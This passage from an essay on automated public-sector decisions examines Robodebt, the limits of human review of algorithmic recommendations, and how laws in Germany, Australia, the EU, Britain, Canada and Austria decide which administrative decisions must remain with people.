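Many people never replied, perhaps because they had moved house or thought their dealings with the department were over. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

In September 2016 the department went from a limited release with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers had previously investigated that many people in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department could now send that many notices in 43 weeks, whereas its officers would have needed 43 years to review them all.

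The extra cases were probably also weaker. The inquiry thought most of the money had probably come from the files officers had already reviewed. The invented debt office halved its error rate as it sped up, but an office that takes its strongest cases first should expect its error rate to rise as it works down the list.

The department also failed to learn from its mistakes. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some of the debts because averaging alone couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The department complied in each case but didn't change the system, so each decision helped only one person. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

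In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone that November. The following year it announced it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The government also settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. The plaintiffs went back to court after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the courts' approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. This would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that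 introduced Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. TRT World also reports that the inquiry found the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

### Whose failure was it?

Robodebt is poor evidence that machines judge badly, because the software just divided an income total from tax data by a number of fortnights, as people had designed it to, and made no judgments. The basic mistake didn't depend on automation. In 2015 the department had also run a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone didn't respond.

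Government lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The next year's Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and in 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and said there was too little admissible evidence to prove criminal offences by the two officials.

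Still, the automation made the harm much worse. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls "removing the human element" a key factor. An officer who rang the invented student about her A$2,600 would have learned within a minute that she had stopped work in December. The officer's manager might have said to ignore this, and Dutch officials did worse things without software. But the department would have needed many officers to review 20,000 cases a week properly, and some might have objected, as Sandra Palmen did in the Netherlands. Because human staff work slowly, an office can do less injustice before someone stops it, but it can also help fewer asylum seekers with the same number of staff.

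An office can keep some of that protection without making everyone wait. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and generally not pursue it while the person is disputing it. A benefits office could do this and still pay well-founded claims within the hour. This is harder with detention, because a court that postpones its decision must either hold the defendant in the meantime or release him. In Dunne's case, the office could easily give her two months to reply before its decision took effect. If she turned out to owe the £840, the office would have lost only two months' use of it.

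## Can a human reviewer supply the judgment a machine lacks?

Two months to reply will help Dunne only if someone at the office reads what she sends and can change the decision because of it. Many governments offer a compromise in which the system recommends and a person decides. This is meant to combine the machine's speed and consistency with the moral judgment that critics say the machine lacks. If it works, the argument against automation loses much of its practical importance, because nobody has to let a machine decide alone.

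For human review to work, the official reviewing Dunne's file needs time to read it. She also needs information the system lacked or overlooked, such as what Dunne says on the telephone. Without it, she can only repeat the system's work more slowly. And she needs the authority to depart from the recommendation without being penalized, for instance by a manager who counts every override as a mistake. An office can announce that it has a human in the loop without providing any of these. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that reviewers may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack time, context or skills, or follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

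These conditions allow the official to disagree with the system, but she also has to disagree in the right cases. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Her review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If 50 out of a thousand recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of them removes 30 mistakes. If she also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 right ones, she adds 38, leaving more mistakes than if she had not reviewed them at all. With a worse system that gets 200 wrong, the same reviewer removes 120 mistakes and adds only 32. A reviewer therefore has to be more discerning to improve on a good system than on a bad one, and she has fewer mistakes to learn from. Most of the bail judges who overrode their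 city's risk scores added more mistakes than they removed.

### What oversight policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and material on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency may be able to avoid this restriction by having someone click a button. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They don't define this precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information for herself.

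Green found little evidence that giving officials discretion, explanations or training protects people. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the system, and they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations have nothing to do with how the algorithm works. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer without enough scrutiny, but doesn't eliminate it. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

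Much of this research concerns predictions and identifications, where researchers can check who was right. It doesn't show whether people weigh hardship better or worse than software. But Green also describes experiments on simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to weigh risk more heavily against other considerations. An official who sees a fraud score beside Dunne's name may likewise think more about whether Dunne lied and less about whether she can pay, without noticing. The official would still make the decision, but the score would have influenced the weighing that the compromise reserves for officials.

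Green thinks the compromise can also be circular. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a decision, and that if it can change one, the court should have looked harder at whether the score was good enough. An office can avoid this problem by using the software for a factual question and leaving the moral one to the official, but it then has to keep the two questions separate.

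### When reviewers resist

Some experiments suggest that people don't defer to machines more than to other people. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

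In a second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor this selective pattern. But they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of discriminatory advice.

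These results don't show that reviewers will catch a machine's errors, since people could defer too much to both algorithms and experts. The selective pattern would be especially harmful in a benefits office. If an official accepted harsh recommendations about claimants who fitted her idea of a cheat but questioned those about other claimants, her review would mainly correct mistakes about people she already trusted. The office's overall error rate might fall while the rate for claimants from a stereotyped group stayed the same.

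The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would enter care was high enough, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and analysed decisions on 11,802 referrals.

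Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those the system had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the cases they investigated, the county provided services in more than half of the underestimated ones, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

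So the staff didn't just obey the score, but they still investigated most of the families the system had wrongly marked. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. They were better at spotting children the system had missed than families it had wrongly marked. That may be a reasonable priority in child protection, but a claimant like Dunne needs a reviewer who notices when suspicion is unjustified.

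The staff had most of what a reviewer needs. They heard the calls, had time to look up the family's history in the county's database, and had learned to interpret such records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, because the database was still correct when the score was wrong. But they judged the scores mainly by comparing them with what the tool would have produced without the fault. Their study shows that people can compensate for a malfunction, which is easier than finding a moral mistake when all the system's facts are correct.

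### Checking a summary

A language model can make even factual mistakes harder to catch, because officials may read its summary instead of the record. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. Copilot "called out something completely different", and the participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if she had not read it.

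This is a second-hand account of one mistake, and an office hears about such mistakes only when somebody catches them. Interviews with 17 people can't show how often officials miss them. An office could measure this by planting errors in the summaries of closed cases and counting how many its staff report.

Checking also uses up the time that the summary was supposed to save. The social worker could see that Copilot was wrong only if she knew what the assessment said. An official who has read a 50-page asylum interview can check the summary, but she no longer needs it much. If she hasn't read the interview, she can judge only whether the summary is clear and plausible, and language models are good at writing clear, plausible summaries. The Home Office still requires officials to read all the evidence, but this rule will protect applicants only if officials have enough time to follow it.

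### Where the blame goes

A reviewer who can't prevent a mistake may still get the blame for it. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man after a facial-recognition system produced an incorrect match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they made the decisions about the system.

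M. C. Elish calls someone in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human overseer can absorb the blame for a system she had little power to control, protecting the people who built it or chose to use it. Lyu and colleagues found a related problem in services for children with special educational needs. Participants described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to do it.

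Responsibility can also fall on no one. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements that allow this "ethics sinks", which typically arise because people treat a machine as responsible and overlook that no person is. If Dunne asks why she must repay £840 and the office answers that the AI assessed her case, that answer gives her nobody to hold to account. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a machine can't be accountable in a person's place, because accountability depends on penalties that the responsible party has a lasting reason to avoid. An official doesn't want to lose her job or her liberty. Developers could make a system avoid penalties, but could remove that tendency just as easily.

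Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable. An office decides who answers for each decision, what records the system keeps and whether staff can check its work, so a sink is a result of institutional and technical design. Schmitz and Bryson's framework has three steps:

1. Maintain clear and just lines of human accountability. The person who answers for a decision must have some freedom to decide differently as well as something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
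2. Ensure that people can verify that the system works correctly. They needn't understand its inner workings if they can check its output against its input, as when it lists the disputed points in two documents.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't undermine the office's legitimacy, which comes from faithfully carrying out what elected representatives decide, or its stewardship, meaning its long-term ability to serve the public.

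The second step is easy to apply to the sum Dunne owes, since an official can compare it with her payslips. It is much harder to apply to a recommendation that recovery would be "unreasonable". The official can check that the system has the facts right and that its reasons are relevant, but to know whether the system weighed those reasons properly, she has to weigh them herself. Schmitz and Bryson say that people can't legitimately be blamed for an output they can't verify. By that standard, an office that gives officials two minutes per waiver can't fairly hold them responsible for the results.

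Their reply refutes the claim that AI must destroy accountability. But the managers who design the arrangement may benefit from having someone else to blame. Green therefore proposes that an agency publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm and its evidence that human oversight will work, then wait for public review and approval before adopting it. Senior staff would then have to defend the system before anything went wrong.

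Frontline officials still need some accountability. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, and suggests putting the users of a system in direct contact with the people it affects. But accountability must not mean punishing an official for disagreeing with the machine. The office could ask her for a short reason whether she follows the recommendation or not. If she has to justify only her overrides, as some agencies require, agreeing will always be less work.

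### Forgetting how to judge

Reviewers also need to be able to judge a case without the machine. If practical wisdom comes with experience, as Aristotle thought, officials who spend years approving its recommendations may lose that skill, and new recruits may never acquire it.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Green cites older automation research in which people's skills deteriorated once a machine took over part of their work. But that research doesn't show that moral judgment declines in the same way. An official who rarely decides a waiver still has to be fair to her colleagues and children, which may preserve some of her moral judgment. One participant in the British interviews mentioned research about AI "eating into critical thinking skills", but her remark is evidence of concern among staff, not of a measured decline.

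The Allegheny study leaves this question open. The staff who resisted wrong scores had learned to do the job without scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would resist them as well. A county could test this by comparing the two groups on the same files. Decision support can also leave more room for judgment, as it seemed to do in the randomised child-protection trial.

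An office can take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. It could have officials decide one file in ten, chosen at random, without seeing the system's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided decisions were changing over the years. It would also take up some of the time the system saves, and if the system were more accurate than the officials, some claimants would get a worse decision to protect everyone else.

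### Facts for the machine, or refusals for the person?

In one version of the compromise, the machine establishes the facts and a person weighs them. In Dunne's case, software would collect the payroll records, calculate the £840 and find the letters about her mother's illness, but it would make no recommendation. The official would read the letters, ring Dunne if anything was unclear, and decide whether recovery was unreasonable.

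Green sees promise in giving people supporting information instead of a specific recommendation. This keeps officials in practice at making decisions and gives them no verdict to defer to. If an office does want a recommendation, he suggests asking the official for a preliminary decision before she sees it, which has improved results in some experiments.

But facts and values are hard to separate in a file like Dunne's. If the software leaves out the month when she stopped opening her post, the official may weigh the remaining facts carefully and still get the answer wrong. Even a heading such as "undeclared income" makes the lapse sound deliberate. The official therefore needs to see the original documents and have some contact with Dunne, so the office will save less time than it hoped.

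The other way is to divide the work by case, so that the machine can grant a request but only a person can refuse it. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) applies a version of this rule to a system for allocating humanitarian aid. The system may queue people for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has so far trained it only on an invented population, so there is no evidence yet of how the rule works with real applicants.

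If a system granted some waivers automatically, officials could spend their time on the people with most to lose. Suppose an office has 1,000 requests and 500 hours of officials' time, or half an hour for each request. If the system correctly grants 600, officials have an hour and a quarter for each of the other 400. Dunne would either keep her money at once or have a person consider her case properly.

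A system that grants a waiver automatically still lacks moral understanding, so anyone who accepts the fourth premise must call the waiver unjustified. Dunne would have little reason to complain, but the public loses £840 if the system was wrong, and a carer who reported her earnings on time may think the result unfair. Nobody is likely to appeal against a waiver, so the office would have to audit a random sample of them to find out whether the system grants too many.

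Referral can also prejudice officials, because they know the machine did not grant these requests. The office could guard against this by mixing in randomly chosen files, as DWP does with benefit advances. Officials would then see some requests that the machine would have granted, which would also show them what a straightforward case looks like.

The rule works less well where one person's gain is another's loss. If an aid budget runs out halfway down a queue, the households at the bottom get nothing, even though nobody has rejected them. Nowak reports that a programme in Togo, which used phone data to rank households by poverty, missed 53 per cent of eligible households in its rural evaluation. A machine that could grant bail but never deny it would still release some defendants who went on to harm people.

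Dunne's case also requires a decision about how the rule treats partial waivers. The model might propose waiving half her debt, which would grant her £420 and refuse her the other £420. If only a person may refuse, an official has to consider the second £420, and that official should read Dunne's letter before seeing the model's proposal.

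## Which decisions does the law keep for people?

To determine which decisions people must make, some legislatures and courts consider whether the law leaves the office a choice. Others consider whether a human mind reached the conclusion or how seriously the result affects the person. They have mostly not based the distinction on whether a request is granted or refused. Several governments have moved towards allowing automation with safeguards instead of reserving decisions for people.

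### Discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an official's freedom in applying an open-ended term. For example, when an examiner marks an essay, a court checks the mark only for certain kinds of mistake. The rule for broadcasting-fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

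Section 35a nearly turns the first premise of the argument against automation into law. Calculation is enough where the law fixes the answer, but a person must decide where the law leaves a choice. Under this rule, a program could calculate that Dunne owes £840, but because the office "may" waive the debt, an official would have to decide whether to waive it.

But the line depends on a decision's legal form, which doesn't always match the need for judgment. If the legislature changed one word, so that the office "must" waive the debt where recovery would be unreasonable, the office would no longer have discretion. It would usually have no margin of assessment either, because German courts review in full how officials apply most open-ended terms, on the theory that each case has one right answer. Section 35a would then no longer prevent automation, although someone would still have to weigh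 Dunne's bereavement against fairness to the carers who reported their earnings.

German benefits have their own procedural code, with a looser rule. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that tax and social law allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Dunne's letter about her mother would plausibly be such a reason, but the office needs some way of noticing it. When the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, adopted its own section 35a, it added a requirement that authorities using automation consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic procedure would not have found. This protects Dunne only if she writes to the office, which she may not do if she has stopped opening its letters.

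Bavaria has gone further and no longer reserves discretionary decisions for people. The state government's bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), allows authorities to use AI and to issue fully automated decisions, subject to other legal requirements, and makes no exception for discretion. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that the state parliament has since passed the law, and that officials previously had to decide all discretionary cases themselves. The government's examples include simple building permits and permission for public events.

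The parliamentary debate repeated much of the philosophical one. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, wanted decisions to be made with understanding rather than by calculation, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, replied that people are fallible too and make decisions that courts overturn. Johannes Becher of the Greens complained that the law lacked restrictions and the transparency citizens need. Opponents also predicted a flood of lawsuits that would shift work from government offices to the courts.

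### A mental process

In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it. The tax office then said he still owed interest, because the official had not read the letter before it went out and had never decided to cancel the interest.

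In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so it was not a decision and Pintarich could not rely on it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to reflect how governments now work, since complex decisions made without any human mental process were becoming common. He also objected to letting an authority disown a letter it had sent in the normal way and that looked like its decision.

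The majority's view assumes that judgment happens in someone's mind, much as Susienka thinks that a judge must endorse a sentence as her own. Yet in Pintarich's case that view protected the office from the taxpayer. If a model wrote to Dunne cancelling her debt and no official had considered her case, the office could argue on the same grounds that it had decided nothing and she still owed £840. If the letter instead demanded the money, she might struggle to challenge it under a law that lets courts review only "decisions". Kerr's approach serves her better in both situations because it lets her hold the office to what it sent, whether or not anyone understood her case.

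A legislature can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia's social security law does this when the head of the department has arranged for a program to decide. Since 1998, British law has allowed "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make social security decisions. These provisions establish who is legally responsible for a decision, but they don't require a person to consider it.

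Austria's general law on administrative procedure requires a human to approve each decision. The Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to a 2026 government bill, describe this rule as requiring an act of will in the individual case, which is incompatible with full automation. The bill creates an exception, and the lower house passed it on 23 September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reported that the upper house's approval, then pending, was considered a formality.

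### The effect on the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether or not the decision calls for judgment. It covers a program that only adds up Dunne's payslips and demands £840 as much as a model that weighs her grief. Read literally, it also covers a system that cancels the debt.

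The Court of Justice made this rule harder to evade in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to answer for a score that only the agency could explain, and the agency would owe the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

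An office therefore can't escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve". If its officials almost always follow the model's recommendation about waivers, the recommendation may already count as the decision. The hotline staff in Allegheny County would be harder to classify, since they followed the score often but not always. Judging whether staff draw "strongly" on a score requires evidence about how they use it. An office needs the same evidence to find out whether its reviewers do any good.

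However, Article 22 allows automated decisions in three cases: when a contract makes them necessary, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, which include most government decisions, it leaves the safeguards to the legislature. The preamble says these should include human intervention, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create the duty by itself. A parliament could therefore authorise software to decide Dunne's waiver. Austria's government relies on this exception, and the Österreichisches Parlament's *Vorblatt und WFA*, an assessment published with the bill, claims that the new law meets Article 22's requirements.

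In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. It keeps the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would change little for a benefits office.

### Safeguards instead of a ban

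Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell the person about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. The Act keeps tighter conditions for sensitive information such as health data, which could matter if Dunne's letter mentioned that she was being treated for depression. Even then, the office could automate the decision if the law authorised this and it served a substantial public interest.

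Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a government policy rather than a statute, binds most federal departments and requires stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, according to how serious, lasting and reversible the effects of its decisions are likely to be. At the lower two levels the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at the upper two a person must make the final decision. Recovering £840 might well fall into one of the lower levels, because the office can refund the money. But the questionnaire rates the system as a whole, so Dunne would be placed on the same level as someone who could easily afford £840, even if paying it meant losing her home.

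Under Austria's new law, ministers must first designate by regulation the areas suitable for automatic decisions. According to OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary press report, officials must be able to intervene at any time, and the authority must run a test phase, keep checking that the decisions are lawful and label them as automatic. State secretary Alexander Pröll said that only mass decisions such as similar grant applications were suitable, and a ministry representative said that AI would not weigh evidence. But the law also covers cases involving discretion or a margin of assessment, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, so Pröll's assurance depends on what future ministers put in the regulations.

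Of the Austrian safeguards, the right to object would help Dunne most. She would have two weeks to object, without having to give reasons, and Heute reports that the automatic decision would then lose its effect retroactively. OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that Muna Duzdar, a governing-party member, told parliament that a person would make the new decision. Unlike an ordinary appeal, an objection wouldn't require Dunne to show that the machine was wrong. This comes close to a right to a human decision that she could use or give up as she liked.

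A human has the last word only for people who object, although OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a government release, concludes that a human always has it. Dunne, who had stopped opening her post, could easily miss a two-week deadline. If wrongly refused claimants objected only as often as people replied in the Robodebt pilots, even a perfect reviewer could correct no more than about 40 per cent of the mistakes. The British safeguards have the same weakness where they depend on the person asking for judgment, because the people whose circumstances most need judging may be the least able to ask.

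Australia, where the damage was greatest, has so far legislated mainly for disclosure. The Robodebt inquiry recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, in addition to the common framework that the government has been considering. A separate privacy reform, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with the help of computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Journalists and campaigners could use these policies to decide what to investigate, but a claimant wouldn't learn from them that a program had calculated her debt, and the reform gives her no right to have a person reconsider it.

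### Risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their use. Nowak, whose aid-allocation system adopts the Act's obligations voluntarily, quotes the high-risk entry for systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". The entry also covers systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a model that advised on Dunne's £840 would normally be high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Some high-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

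The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to make each decision, so an office could let a model decide waivers under supervision and still comply. The Act's preamble is stricter about courts. It says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

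The risk approach treats the technology, as well as the decision, as a source of danger. The Act's preamble excludes from its definition of AI programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. By that test, the Robodebt software would probably not count as AI, and neither would a program that recovered every overpayment in full. A language model built to take Dunne's bereavement into account would face far more regulation than a program that could not consider it. One reason for the difference is that people can inspect a written rule before it harms anyone, but Robodebt ran for years on a rule that was easy to inspect.

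### Removing the judgment

Under a law like section 35a, a government can automate a discretionary decision by abolishing the discretion. The legislature could repeal Dunne's waiver and require the office to recover every overpayment in full. A program could then send all the letters without breaking the rule, because the decisions would no longer involve judgment.

Repealing the waiver also saves money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office handles 10,000 overpayments of £840 a year, that an official needs an hour to consider each waiver, and that 5 per cent of the claimants deserve a full one. Repeal saves 10,000 hours of work and brings in another £420,000 from 500 people who should not have had to pay. A law meant to protect moral judgment can therefore give the government a reason to get rid of that judgment.

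The Dutch rule for childcare allowances shows how unjust a rule without exceptions can be. The courts first read it as allowing none. The highest court later let officials consider hardship, which made the rule fairer but harder to automate.

Removing discretion isn't always unjust, however. The legislature could instead cancel every overpayment that built up while the claimant was nursing a dying parent. A program could apply that rule if it had reliable records, and Dunne would not have to depend on which official opened her file. Like any such rule, it would cover some people who don't need it and miss others who do. The public might reasonably accept the first fault, and the legislature could make up for the second by keeping discretion for anyone the rule didn't cover.

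Bavaria lets machines exercise discretion, which removes the incentive to abolish it. The law can then remain flexible, whereas section 35a rules out full automation of any decision that involves discretion. But this flexibility protects claimants only if the machine responds to their circumstances, and an authority could find that out only by testing it on cases like theirs. Of the two 2026 reforms, Austria's is more careful about this because it makes testing a condition of automation.

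### Showing the trade-offs

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a different role for AI in American government. Modern problems need expert agencies, but the more complex an agency's work becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to check. The law responded by requiring records, reasons and procedures, which have themselves become a burden. In Caputo's example, changing one number, the limit on fine-particle air pollution, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a preamble of about 200 pages.

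Caputo wants AI to make such decisions easier to understand by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions and trade-offs behind an agency's conclusion, so that the people who oversee the agency could examine them. In a bail court, such software would show the moral choice involved in setting a risk threshold and leave that choice to the legislature or the judge. In Dunne's office, it might show that waiving half the debt puts hardship ahead of equal treatment of other carers, and an official would then decide.

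This answers Johnson's worry that values enter computer decisions unnoticed, if the software finds the important trade-offs in a record that can run to thousands of pages.

The proposal also includes three legal changes for agencies that use AI in their own decisions. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitored it, and the version in use. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards, and no longer simply because of its expertise. The law would also specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, which would require the agency to follow a formal procedure first.

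The audits would save work because one evaluation could support thousands of an agency's decisions. But a system can pass an audit for accuracy and fairness and still be wrong about Dunne, so she would need a way to challenge her own result as well as the system's record. The rule about updates covers a problem that most of the other laws barely address. If a developer released a model update that gave bereavement less weight, the office's policy on waivers would change without anyone voting on it or announcing it. If the change were large enough, Caputo's rule would require the office to go through a formal process before the new version decided any cases.
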